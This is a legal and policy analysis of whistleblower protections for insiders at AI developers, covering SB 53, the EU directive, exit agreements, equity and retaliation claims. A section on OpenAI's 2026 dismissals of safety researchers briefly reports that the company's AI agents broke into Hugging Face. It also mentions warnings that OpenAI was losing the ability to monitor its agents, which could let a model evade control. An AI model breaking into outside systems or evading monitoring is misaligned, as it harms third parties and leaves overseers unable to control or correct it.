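New York's financial regulator fined the bank itself $15 million in December 2018. Orrick's *NYDFS fines international bank $15 million after whistleblower investigation* (2018) reports the regulator's finding that several senior managers had failed to follow the bank's whistleblowing procedures, which allegedly allowed Staley, the chief executive, to conduct his search. Hamblin (2019), in *NYDFS fines Barclays US$15 million for Staley's pursuit of informant*, says Staley tried to find out who wrote both letters, but the PRA found that he did not pursue the employees' letter.

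The distinction may have mattered little in practice. Staley thought the same people had probably written both letters, and the PRA pointed out that finding the shareholder could lead him to the employees. A search for someone who seems to have no legal protection can therefore expose a reporter whose report is protected.

Barclays' security team failed to identify the letter's writer even though it knew when and where the writer had bought the postage. Those facts excluded few people, since the writer could have been anyone inside or outside a global bank who knew about the executive's past. If the invented developer learned where and when someone had posted a letter, it would need to check the movements of only eight people, and their calendars and building pass records might well be enough to identify the writer.

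At Barclays, the compliance department was also separate from the people looking for the writer, and it stopped their search for almost two weeks. The invented developer's chief executive and head of security are both among the eight. If they agreed to look for the reporter, the company might have nobody else who knew enough to object.

The fines are of limited use as a precedent for AI companies. Staley broke a rule on the conduct of senior bankers because he had a conflict of interest and did not properly consult the people responsible for whistleblowing. SB 53 imposes no comparable personal duty on the chief executive of an AI developer. The PRA and FCA also did not apply a general ban on unmasking, and Barclays' own policy allowed it where investigators found that allegations were false and malicious.

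### What the law says about unmasking

Article 16 of the European Union's directive comes closer to such a ban. It forbids disclosing a reporter's identity to anyone beyond the staff authorised to handle reports without the reporter's explicit consent. The same rule covers any other information from which someone could deduce the identity "directly or indirectly".

That addition is especially valuable in a small group. If the employee in Dublin reported internally and quoted a memo that only three people had opened, the person handling the report could not lawfully tell the chief executive which memo it was. An official could not lawfully pass that detail on either. Member states must penalise breaches of this duty. An official who receives a report by mistake is also barred from revealing anything that might identify the reporter. An authority can skip its usual acknowledgement if sending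 one would put the reporter's identity at risk.

Despite the duty to keep a reporter's identity confidential, national or EU law may require disclosure in an investigation or court case where this is necessary and proportionate, including to protect the rights of the person accused. Article 22 guarantees that person the right to be heard and to see their file. An authority must first warn the reporter and explain its reasons in writing, unless the warning would jeopardise the proceedings. In a group of eight, a fair hearing for the chief executive may require evidence that points to one person, and removing the name would do little to hide the reporter's identity.

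Article 16 governs people who disclose a reporter's identity, but doesn't expressly forbid a chief executive to deduce it from the company's own logs. The employee in Dublin could argue that such a search was intimidation, which the directive counts as retaliation, or an attempt to hinder reporting, which member states must penalise. EU data protection law might also limit the use of personal data for this purpose. These arguments are reasonable, but less certain than an explicit prohibition would be.

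If the company identified an employee who had reported anonymously, Article 6 would still protect the employee against retaliation, provided the report met the directive's other conditions.

SB 53 offers less protection. LawAI notes that it does not explicitly bar a company from trying to find out who used its anonymous channel. The law also has no equivalent of Article 16's rule on information that could reveal a reporter's identity. The quarterly updates to officers and directors spread such information, because they must include the disclosures themselves.

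The text that the California Legislature passed also treats reports held by the state unevenly. When the Attorney General forwards a report to another part of government, the office must strongly consider risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security. The text does not list the reporter's confidentiality there, although it does bar the Attorney General's published annual report from compromising it. The omission may be an oversight, and nothing prevents the Attorney General from protecting the reporter anyway. But in a small group, an unsigned report forwarded in full could identify the reporter as clearly as a name would.

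An employee who learned that the company was trying to identify them as the reporter might ask a California court to stop it. SB 53 lets covered employees seek temporary orders and requires judges to consider the "chilling effect" on their colleagues. But the court would need reasonable cause to believe that the company had violated the law, and trying to identify a reporter may not be a violation by itself. The employee would probably also have to reveal that they were the reporter.

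The law must also deal with companies that identify the wrong person. The directive protects colleagues who are connected with the reporter and could suffer retaliation, which should cover someone wrongly suspected. SB 53 forbids a developer from retaliating against a covered employee "for disclosing" information, which fits poorly when the employee disclosed nothing. Section 1102.5 is clearer because it also forbids retaliation against an employee who the employer believes has reported a violation.

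### Whether published statistics could expose someone

California's Attorney General must publish yearly summaries of whistleblower reports from 2027. The summaries will conceal individuals' identities well if they cover hundreds of reports, but in the first years they may cover only one or two.

A summary stating only that one report was received would not identify anybody. Suppose that four developers have 20 covered employees each and the invented developer has two, so the report could have come from any of 82 people. If the summary added that the report concerned safeguards on a model in internal use, most readers would learn little more, but the invented developer's managers would recognise their own conduct and could narrow the possible reporters from 82 to two.

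Even a count of reports without any description might lead a company that knew it was breaking its framework to check its logs for the reporter, because the company would learn that a covered employee somewhere had reported something. If the count were zero, the company would learn that the Attorney General had reviewed no such report that year.

SB 53 gives the Attorney General grounds to withhold identifying details from the public summary of whistleblower reports, because the summary must not compromise a covered employee's confidentiality. The office could leave out the subject of a report when numbers are small, combine several years, or give a range such as "fewer than five". The public would then learn less about whether anyone uses the law and how the state responds. A range alone would be a sensible compromise at first, because the details that help the public least, such as the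 type of model and the month, are the most likely to help an employer identify the reporter.

The risk is smaller in Europe. Each year, member states tell the European Commission how many reports their authorities received, how many investigations followed and how those turned out. The figures cover every field in which the directive applies, from food safety to tax, so one report about an AI developer would be hard to pick out. The directive does not require such figures for reports to the AI Office. If the Office published its own, it would face the same problem as California, since it supervises few developers.

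### The employer's reasons for keeping logs

A developer has good reasons to record who opens what. A thief who copied a model's weights could run the model without the developer's safeguards, and competitors would pay for its designs. Without logs, a large developer would struggle to detect unauthorised access to weights, which can count as a critical safety incident under SB 53. Limiting access to a few people also makes theft less likely, so the same decision that improves security often leaves a reporter with a small anonymity set.

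Both legal systems recognise the employer's interest in secrecy, and the directive bars authorities from using or disclosing trade secrets beyond what is needed to follow up a report. Employers can also fairly object that anonymous accusations may be false. Barclays' investigators found the allegations in both letters unsubstantiated, and Staley believed he was protecting an employee whose character was under attack.

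These reasons justify keeping logs, but they do much less to justify letting the person accused in a report decide how the logs are used. Barclays' policy was about right. It let investigators who were independent of the accused decide whether anyone could try to identify a reporter, and only after they had found the allegations false and malicious. An AI developer could adopt the same rule without weakening its security.

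The rule would be harder to apply when the company does not know what kind of disclosure it is investigating. Staff who notice that someone copied a secret memo can't responsibly ignore it, but they cannot tell from the log whether it went to a competitor, a journalist or the Attorney General. A legitimate investigation of theft may therefore end up identifying a whistleblower. The company could often investigate the copying without learning who had also written to a regulator if there were 800 people, but this would be hard with only eight.

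## Working out what confidentiality agreements and equity can still prevent

A company that fears a report can ask each insider to promise silence in advance, and arrange their pay so that they would lose money by speaking up. The law stops companies from enforcing many of these promises against someone who goes to a regulator, but a person who has signed one may not know that.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

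Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. The software developer Willison quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper, who read the agreement, as saying that even acknowledging it existed broke it. Anyone who refused to sign or later broke the agreement could lose all their vested equity, the shares they had already earned. Gizmodo reports that chief executive Sam Altman and others had signed documents allowing this, although Altman said he had not known about it.

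Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. By his own account, the shares made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. He kept them, according to the biographical article *Daniel Kokotajlo (researcher)*. But he had signed a confidentiality agreement when he joined OpenAI, and refusing the exit agreement did not release him from it.

OpenAI backed down within a week of Piper's first article in Vox. According to NBC Los Angeles, it told former employees that it had not cancelled anyone's vested shares and would not, whether or not they had signed the agreement. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that the company released most of them from their promises not to criticise it. The exceptions were people whose agreements also barred OpenAI from criticising them.

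OpenAI still controlled when people could sell, because its shares did not trade on an exchange and employees had to wait for sales that the company arranged. In at least two of these sales, former employees could sell no more than $2 million of shares, compared with $10 million for current employees, according to Newsio (2024), which reproduces a CNBC report. In June 2024 OpenAI promised to treat both groups alike. That December, Goldman (2024) reported that about 400 current and former employees could sell shares to the Japanese investor SoftBank.

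The "Right to Warn" letter of June 2024, whose signatories included Kokotajlo, asked AI companies not to use non-disparagement agreements or threats to vested shares against people who raise concerns about risk. It also asked for an anonymous way to report concerns to a company's board, regulators and an independent expert body, and for protection for people who go public if those routes fail. The letter accepted that companies may protect trade secrets. The four signatories then working at OpenAI all withheld their names.

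In July 2024, it became public that unnamed whistleblowers had complained to the SEC about OpenAI's agreements. They alleged that the agreements made staff give up their right to SEC whistleblower rewards and get the company's consent before giving information to federal regulators. The SEC normally keeps its investigations confidential, so it may not say publicly whether the allegations were true. Such terms would be more serious than limits on public criticism, because they could keep regulators from getting the information they need to act.

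### What a confidentiality clause can stop

A confidentiality clause can lawfully stop an insider from giving company secrets to a competitor, a friend or, in most cases, a journalist. OpenAI (2026) defends its own agreements by citing trade secrets and the national security implications of its technology. An insider who published a detailed account of how to switch off a model's safeguards might also help someone do it. These are strong reasons against publication, but much weaker ones against a report to an official who must keep it secret.

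Several laws therefore make exceptions for reports to officials. SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone, including private companies, to impede people from communicating with the SEC about possible securities violations, such as by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. In 2015 the SEC fined the engineering company KBR $130,000 over the wording of a confidentiality statement, without any evidence that the statement had stopped anyone from reporting. At the invented developer, the rule would protect a report to the SEC that the company had lied to investors about its safeguards, but not a report to another agency.

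Trade-secret law has a broader exception. Under 18 U.S.C. 1833(b), a person is not liable under federal or state trade-secret law for revealing a secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This covers the contractor's engineer and the outside evaluator, whom SB 53 leaves out. If either told California's Attorney General that the developer had broken its framework, the developer could not win a trade-secret claim over that report.

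However, the immunity does not cover a warning about a danger that breaks no law, and the EU's AI Office does not appear to count as a federal, state or local authority. The immunity also does not address dismissal or claims for breach of contract. A court might refuse to enforce a contract against someone who reported a crime, but the evaluator could have to pay for a lawsuit to find out.

SB 53 forbids a frontier developer from making or enforcing a contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected disclosure. For other employees in California, section 1102.5 bars rules and policies that prevent reports of illegal conduct to the government, but it has an exception for trade secrets. A research lead who is not a covered employee should therefore report that the safeguards are off without describing how they work. The company could hardly claim that breaking a published promise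 is a trade secret, but it might well claim that the model's design is one.

The employee in Dublin has the clearest position. Under Article 21 of the EU directive, people who make a protected report do not break any restriction on disclosing information, as long as they had reasonable grounds to believe the report was necessary to reveal a breach. The article also covers trade secrets, but it does not excuse someone who committed a separate crime, such as hacking, to get the information. Article 24 prevents employers from using a contract or policy to take these rights away.

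### What a promise not to criticise adds

Someone who has signed a non-disparagement agreement can break it by criticising the company, even if the criticism relies only on public facts. Companies often ask for this promise in return for severance pay, partly because they can't easily answer a dismissed employee's public accusations without revealing private information about that employee.

The rules that protect reports to authorities generally apply no matter what the contract calls the restriction. California also restricts non-disparagement agreements that would stop employees from disclosing workplace conduct they reasonably believe is unlawful. Legislators wrote that rule mainly to address harassment and discrimination, and it is unclear whether a court would apply it to an AI developer that broke its framework. The rule does not protect someone who tells a newspaper that a developer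 is acting lawfully but recklessly.

What an employee would lose by refusing to sign matters as much as the wording. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged in 2024 that the company had routinely included non-disparagement terms in severance agreements. He said it had never tied them to vested shares, was removing them, and would not enforce them against anyone raising safety concerns. One former employee replied that his agreement had explicitly forbidden him to reveal that it existed. A person who turned down Anthropic's terms would have lost extra pay, which is a much weaker threat than losing shares they had already earned.

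### What shares can prevent without any threat

Unvested shares can keep employees quiet even if their contracts never mention criticism. Shares typically vest over several years, and employees who leave lose any that haven't vested, so anyone who expects to be fired for speaking up has a reason to wait.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after four months there and two months before any of his shares would have vested, and warned publicly that AI could kill everyone. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, calls him a whistleblower, but he told her that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He was warning about the industry's direction, so he had no secret to reveal. He still held shares in OpenAI, his previous employer.

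Coxon said that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation, which made his warning harder to dismiss. But people who keep their jobs can sometimes say similar things. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon. Equity seems to do less to prevent general warnings, which a company may tolerate or even agree with, than it does to prevent reports that management has done something specific.

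People who have left can remain dependent on the company for years. Andrew Ho quit OpenAI in July 2026 after eight months with about $700,000 in shares, a large part of his wealth. In *‘I’m just stuck’* (Roytburg, 2026), he said he could not sell them until OpenAI had gone public and a further waiting period had passed. He still said publicly that AI companies were overvalued. But someone in his position who had evidence of misconduct would have to consider that reporting it could reduce the value of shares they could not sell.

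An employer that cancelled someone's shares or excluded them from a sale because of a protected disclosure would probably be retaliating. S. 1792 helps because it covers former employees and the terms of their "post-employment". But a contract may give the company complete discretion over who can sell and when, so it can leave someone out without giving a reason. A stock-market listing largely removes this power once the waiting period ends, since shareholders can then sell through a broker.

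### Arbitration

An arbitration clause sends disputes with an employer to a private decision-maker, and an employee who has signed one usually cannot sue in court. The clause does not stop anyone from reporting to an authority, or the authority from suing the company. But arbitration hearings are normally private, so other insiders may never learn that the company punished a colleague for reporting, or that the colleague won.

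Sarbanes-Oxley bars employers from forcing retaliation claims under it into arbitration. Dodd-Frank has no such bar for its own retaliation claims, as federal appeals courts held in *Khazin v. TD Ameritrade* (2014) and *Daly v. Citigroup* (2019). The safety lead at a private developer, who would have to rely on Dodd-Frank, might therefore be unable to bring a good claim in court. Claims under SB 53 face a similar problem because the Federal Arbitration Act overrides most state limits on arbitration.

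S. 1792, a bill the U.S. Senate is considering, would prevent any agreement from requiring AI whistleblowers to go through arbitration or mediation before using the bill's remedies. Article 24 of the EU directive likewise covers arbitration agreements signed before a dispute arose.

### Secrecy that comes with government work

If the invented developer did classified work, its staff would owe secrecy to the government as well as to the company. Giving classified information to a journalist, or to a state official without clearance, can be a crime, and no contract with the developer can change that. Staff could lawfully disclose it only to people authorised to receive it, such as an inspector general (an official who investigates wrongdoing within a federal agency) or the intelligence committees of Congress.

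Government work can also give insiders more protection. Under 41 U.S.C. 4712, employees of most federal contractors and subcontractors may report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety to an inspector general or a member of Congress, among others, and no employment agreement can waive that right. A parallel law covers defence contracts. Both laws exclude much intelligence work, and neither allows anyone to give classified information to a person without clearance. A court might also require some connection between the danger and the contract. If the invented developer sold its model to a federal agency, these laws might still protect a research lead who warned about the missing safeguards. Their protection does not depend on the research lead's job duties.

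### What developers have promised since 2024

OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024, and Anthropic published part of its own in December 2025. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) lists Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral as other major developers that had not published theirs in full.

OpenAI's current policy, revised in January (OpenAI 2026), allows much more than its old exit agreements did. Staff may report to any outside authority, such as California's Attorney General, without telling the company first. The policy covers everyone who provides services to OpenAI, which would include an engineer supplied by a contractor. OpenAI also promises not to punish people who refuse to take part in misconduct, a protection that S. 1792 lacks.

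OpenAI's policy still treats leaking to the media as misconduct, except where the law protects it. Taking documents out of OpenAI's systems is also misconduct "unless protected by law", as is using communication channels the company has not approved. A company with rules like these may be able to discipline someone for how they collected or discussed their evidence, without mentioning the report.

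How OpenAI handles an internal report depends on what the reporter calls it. The company investigates possible misconduct, which includes breaking the law or intentionally violating its AI safety policies. Its compliance team handles an "AI Safety Concern" without a formal investigation. The team checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, and may take the matter to senior leadership or a board committee. If the invented developer had the same policy and the safety lead reported only that the model was dangerous, the compliance team could find that the chief executive had made an informed decision and close the matter. The safety lead should therefore say explicitly that the company has broken the law.

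Anthropic's policy covers only breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing catastrophic risk. AIWI says outside research partners and evaluators can apparently use it. Reports go to the executive responsible for the scaling policy, or to Anthropic's president if they concern that executive. An Anthropic employee who described an earlier version in 2024 conceded that when only one person could have made a report, the company could do little beyond promising not to retaliate.

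Whether a company publishes its whistleblowing policy is also a poor guide to the policy's quality. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025), which scored individual items up to 10, gave Google 4.9, OpenAI 4.8, Anthropic 4.7, Meta 2.2 and xAI 1.0. Google received its score even though the institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) found that Google DeepMind had no public policy. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which METR says includes whistleblower protections.

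These policies encourage people to report internally first, which carries a risk of retaliation. AIWI cites SEC figures in which 75% of people behind successful cases had first reported inside the company, compared with 95% of those in documented retaliation cases. This may be partly because an employer cannot retaliate over a report it does not know about.

### Why eight people are easier to bind

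OpenAI used similar exit documents for many people. Once a few had shown theirs to a journalist, everyone who had signed knew that others were in the same position, and the company had to answer to all of them at once. The invented developer could instead negotiate eight different contracts. One research lead might accept a bonus that depends on staying for three years, while the contractor's engineer signs a stricter confidentiality agreement through another firm. If each contract also forbade discussing its terms, none of the eight could easily find out what the others had agreed to.

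A company can also afford generous terms when few people receive them. Giving eight people an extra $5 million each in shares would cost $40 million. Doing the same for 5,300 employees, the number Anthropic had in September 2026, would cost $26.5 billion. A company that needs only a few human employees can pay each of them enough to make leaving very expensive, and it may do so only to keep their skills, not to silence them.

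A small group also makes the contract easier to enforce, because the company has to know who broke it before it can sue or withhold shares. Each of the eight therefore has more reason to take the contract seriously.

### Comparing the loss with an award

A court can compensate someone who loses their job for reporting, but perhaps not for most of what they lost. Suppose the invented developer fires a research lead over a protected disclosure, and the research lead sues under a law that awards double back pay, as Dodd-Frank does and S. 1792 would. All the figures below are assumptions:

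- The research lead earns a salary of $400,000.
- They have $3 million in unvested shares, which would vest at $1 million a year over three years.
- They are out of work for a year, then find a job with the same salary but no shares.
- The case takes two years, they have a 50% chance of winning, and they do not return to the developer.

The $1 million a year in shares is close to what Ho earned in shares each year. The research lead loses $3.4 million, made up of $400,000 in salary and $3 million in shares. The result depends mainly on whether the court counts the shares as back pay, which S. 1792 does not specify.

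| | Back pay excludes shares | Back pay includes shares |
|---|---|---|
| Research lead's loss | $3.4 million | $3.4 million |
| Back pay over two years | $0.4 million | $2.4 million |
| Award after doubling | $0.8 million | $4.8 million |
| Average value at a 50% chance of winning | $0.4 million | $2.4 million |

If the court excludes the shares, the award for winning replaces less than a quarter of the research lead's loss. If it includes them, the award more than covers the loss, but the research lead would need a 71% chance of winning to break even on average.

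The example leaves out interest, legal costs and any further damages for the lost shares. It also assumes that the whistleblower does badly in the job market. If the new employer offered shares at the same rate, the loss would fall to $1.4 million. A well-known AI researcher might get such an offer, though a reputation for reporting employers could make it harder.

### When a void clause still works

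An unenforceable clause can still keep someone quiet. Suppose the safety lead has $2 million in vested shares and a contract that cancels them if they criticise the company to anyone. A lawyer says there is a 95% chance that a court would refuse to enforce the clause against a report to the Attorney General. The remaining 5% chance of losing the shares is an expected loss of $100,000, and the safety lead gains no money by reporting. Only a lawsuit would settle whether the clause is enforceable, and the safety lead would first have to report and see whether the company cancelled the shares.

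It therefore matters whether a law punishes companies for including such a clause or only refuses to enforce it. The SEC can fine a company for the wording alone, so lawyers have a reason to remove it. SB 53 also prohibits the contract itself, although only for covered employees. S. 1792 would make waivers of the rights it grants unenforceable but sets no penalty for including one, so a developer could leave the clause in and hope employees believed it was enforceable.

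Telling people about their rights would remove some of the doubt, and federal trade-secret law gives employers a reason to do it. A company that fails to mention the whistleblower immunity in an employee's confidentiality agreement cannot recover extra damages or legal fees from that employee in a federal trade-secret case. But the agreement can satisfy this rule by referring to a company policy, which the employee may never read.

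The same immunity covers telling a lawyer a trade secret in confidence in order to report a suspected violation. So each of the eight can get advice on their contract and what they have seen before deciding whether to report, even if they cannot ask one another.

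## Proving retaliation and obtaining a remedy

A lawyer advising the safety lead would also have to explain what happens if the company dismisses them for reporting. Under section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower rule, the safety lead could sue, and would have to show that each of the following is more likely than not:

- They made a protected disclosure.
- The employer knew this, or believed it.
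- The employer then harmed them, for instance by dismissing them.
- The disclosure contributed to that decision.

The company can still win if it proves that it would have dismissed the safety lead anyway.

### How much each side has to prove

In many American employment disputes, the employer only has to give a lawful reason for a dismissal. The employee must then prove that the reason is a pretext, which is hard for someone who has just lost access to the company's records.

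Several whistleblower laws use an easier test. The employee need only show that the disclosure was a contributing factor, meaning that it played some part in the decision, even if other reasons mattered more. The employer must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same without the disclosure. If a judge thought it 60% likely that the company would have dismissed the safety lead anyway, the company would win under the usual civil standard but would probably lose under this one. (Courts do not use exact percentages, but clear and convincing evidence has to show a high probability.)

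Section 1102.6 of California's Labor Code sets this test for claims under section 1102.5, but some courts ignored it until *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022). Wallen Lawson, who worked for a paint manufacturer, said that his manager had told him to mix slow-selling paint to the wrong colour so that the company would not have to buy it back from a retailer. He reported this, and the company later fired him, citing poor performance. A federal judge rejected his claim before trial because he had not shown that the company's stated reason was a pretext, but California's Supreme Court held that section 1102.6 did not require him to show this.

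In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously that a whistleblower suing under Sarbanes-Oxley does not have to prove "retaliatory intent". UBS had dismissed Trevor Murray, a research strategist, after he told his manager that colleagues on the trading desk were pressing him to slant his reports. A jury found for him, but an appeals court overturned the verdict because the judge had not told the jury that he must prove such intent. The Supreme Court's ruling helps whistleblowers in AI cases, because a chief executive may feel no hostility towards the safety lead and simply want to finish a project without further objections.

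The employee must still prove that the disclosure actually contributed to the employer's decision. In 2025 the appeals court overturned Murray's verdict a second time because the judge had told the jury it was enough if his report "tended to affect" the decision.

SB 53 sets the same two-part test for covered employees, and S. 1792 would use it too. Dodd-Frank does not include this test, and courts have generally required stronger proof of causation under that act. If the invented developer is privately owned and the safety lead's claim rests on having reported fraud to the SEC, the claim will be harder to prove than one under California law.

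Since 2024, California has also presumed retaliation under section 98.6 of the Labor Code if an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a protected report, although the employer can rebut this. The presumption refers to the chapter that contains section 1102.5. SB 53's protections are in a separate chapter, so the presumption might not help a covered employee who warned of a danger that broke no law.

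The employee in Dublin has less to prove. Under Article 21 of the EU directive, once an employee shows that they made a protected report and then suffered harm, the court must presume that the harm was retaliation unless the employer proves it had "duly justified grounds". The directive does not set a standard of proof for the employer, so an Irish court might accept weaker evidence than a Californian court would.

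### What changes in a team of eight

In a large company, a retaliation claim often fails because the manager who dismissed the employee had never heard of the report. That defence would be hard to believe at the invented developer, because the chief executive is one of the eight and would probably both learn of a report and decide how to respond. If the report was anonymous, though, the company could deny knowing who sent it, and any records of a search for the reporter would become the employee's best evidence.

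Retaliation is much harder to prove by comparing the reporter with colleagues when the group is small. Suppose that 20 people at a large developer copied files to a personal device against the rules, four of them had reported a concern, and the company dismissed only those four. If it had picked four of the 20 at random, the chance of picking exactly those four would be 1 in 4,845. If instead two people in a team of eight copied files, one of them had reported a concern, and the company dismissed only that one, the chance would be 1 in 2, which is almost no evidence of retaliation. The company could also point to real differences between the two, since no two people in a team of eight have quite the same job.

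Employers can also more plausibly say they have lost trust in an employee. A company with hundreds of teams can move a distrusted employee to another one, but this is not possible when the whole project is eight people working on the company's most dangerous model. A court would have to ask what caused the loss of trust. If the chief executive stopped trusting the safety lead because of a report to the Attorney General, the dismissal is retaliation. If the safety lead had also lied about where a copy of the model's weights was, the company would have a separate and much better reason for the dismissal. The two reasons may be hard to separate if the company discovered the lie only because it was looking for whoever had made the report.

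A developer that is replacing its staff with AI systems can also argue in its defence that it no longer needs the safety lead's job, and this may be true. The most useful evidence would be the date it decided to automate the role. A decision made six months before the report would help the company considerably, while one made a week afterwards would help the safety lead.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

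On 1 October 2026, for example, OpenAI dismissed Jasmine Wang, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, who all worked on safety. Two of them had helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that Korbak was the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research, the two nonprofits OpenAI had let examine its records of the attack.

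OpenAI suspected the three researchers of leaking details of its model designs to an outside safety researcher. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) names him as Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood. Security staff looked at the three researchers' phones and found that some of the three had set their Signal messages to Greenblatt to disappear. A week later, OpenAI called them to separate meetings at the same time and dismissed them, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report carried by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

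The researchers each report a different explanation from OpenAI. Balesni says the company told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. Korbak says the company told him, only verbally and without details, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He says that talking to METR was his job, and he believes the real reason was that he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Wang says that OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She says she had once needed access to the inbox for work and later could not get the IT department to remove it.

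On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees. They wrote that they had acted within the company's working norms at the time and had not been the source of the press article that started the leak investigation. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports their claims that they had discussed their outside contacts with board members and senior executives, and that Wang had told an executive when she accidentally opened a sensitive email. According to the letter, as quoted in an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

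Most of the letter's requests concerned OpenAI's future conduct. The researchers asked the company to keep its promise to bring in outside safety auditors, preserve its ability to monitor its most advanced models, and let safety staff talk openly with outside experts. They also asked it to explain clearly how employees may work with outside organisations, a request thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. They feared that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak.

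OpenAI replied on 9 October in a statement that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces in full. OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". It said the firings were not about raising safety concerns, that critical debate happens there every day, and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It also said it would remain "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes, and that it had supported the three researchers' work and valued their willingness to challenge ideas.

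OpenAI did not say what the further breach was, saying that it generally keeps employment matters private and did not think a public exchange would resolve anything. It agreed with the letter on monitoring and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. It also told NPR that the researchers had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.

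On 29 October, 20 House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the dispute. They asked him to explain by 13 November what the three had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissal, and to say whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. They also wrote that two OpenAI employees, whom Constantin does not name, warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests.

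On 16 November, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over that attack. He alleges that the company misled the public about safety and that its conduct is a "public nuisance", a state-law claim that lets him ask a judge to order changes to its business. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) does not mention the dismissals. The three researchers do not appear to have sued.

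### How a claim by the researchers might go

No court has considered these facts, and the public record contains too little evidence to decide whose account is right. But it is possible to analyse which parts of a claim would be strong or weak.

Korbak would first have to identify a protected disclosure. His warnings to his superiors may qualify. SB 53 protects reports to a person with authority over the employee, and Korbak has a good argument that he was a covered employee because he worked on safety and helped investigate a serious incident. He would also need reasonable cause to believe that OpenAI was creating a catastrophic risk or violating chapter 25.1, the part of SB 53 that regulates developers. A model that no one can monitor could evade its developer's control, which is a danger the law lists. But a general argument that one research direction is less safe than another might not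 be specific enough. If he had told a manager that the company was departing from its published framework, section 1102.5 would offer a simpler claim. The researchers' public statements don't indicate that any of them put it that way.

Conversations with METR or Greenblatt are much less likely to qualify, because neither is a public authority or a superior at OpenAI, and so neither is among SB 53's listed recipients. Korbak could argue that he was reporting inside the company, because OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate. That argument has some appeal but little support in the statute's text, because METR's staff had no authority over him and were not OpenAI employees. SB 53 would probably not protect someone whom OpenAI dismissed solely for what they told METR, even if METR was the best-informed recipient available, though it could have protected them if they had sent the same information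 to the Attorney General.

The researchers' claim would therefore probably depend on showing that their internal warnings contributed to the decision, even if their outside contacts also played a part. Nobody disputes that OpenAI dismissed them, and it could hardly deny that it knew of their views, since it said in its own statement that it "championed their voices".

Several facts would support a causal link. OpenAI reportedly gave the three nothing in writing, each describes a different explanation, and the company later referred to a breach it did not identify. Courts often treat changing explanations as a sign that the stated reason is not the real one. But the three may have broken different rules, and a company may keep quiet in public to protect their privacy or its own position in a lawsuit.

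The timing favours OpenAI, because Korbak had raised concerns for months without losing his job and the dismissals came soon after a suspected leak. But the researchers could argue that their warnings made them the obvious suspects. If the company searched their phones because they were critics, and would not have found the disappearing messages otherwise, their warnings might still have contributed to the dismissals.

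Comparisons with other employees could settle much of this. More than a thousand AI company employees signed the July letter on pacing, and OpenAI could point to critics who still work there. OpenAI also says that many of its researchers work productively with outside safety organisations. A court would want to know whether those researchers also used Signal with disappearing messages. OpenAI's explanation would look weak if they did and kept their jobs, but much stronger if they all used approved channels. Unlike the invented developer, OpenAI is large enough for such a comparison.

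OpenAI would then have to prove its defence separately for each researcher, by clear and convincing evidence. Evidence about Wang's access to an executive's inbox would be irrelevant to why it dismissed Balesni. The company would also have to show that it *would* have dismissed each of them without the warnings, not merely that its rules allowed it to. Because the messages have vanished, the researchers cannot use them to show that the contents were harmless, and OpenAI cannot use them to show that the contents included secrets. The contents would matter less if OpenAI could prove that it consistently dismisses people for using unapproved channels, whatever they say there.

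An employee can prove that the company's stated reason for dismissing her was untrue and still lose a retaliation claim, because the law may not protect the objection she raised. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had objected to a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, OpenAI said it had dismissed her for sex discrimination against a male colleague, and that her departure had nothing to do with any issue she had raised. She called the allegation false. Even if she could disprove it, objecting to a lawful product would not normally be a protected disclosure unless she had said that the launch would break the law or create a danger the law covers.

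### How often complaints succeed

Federal figures suggest that few complaints end in a ruling for the employee. The Labor Department's Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) investigates retaliation complaints under more than 20 laws, including Sarbanes-Oxley. The Government Accountability Office found that about 21% of the complaints OSHA closed in fiscal year 2007 ended in the employee's favour, nearly all through settlements.

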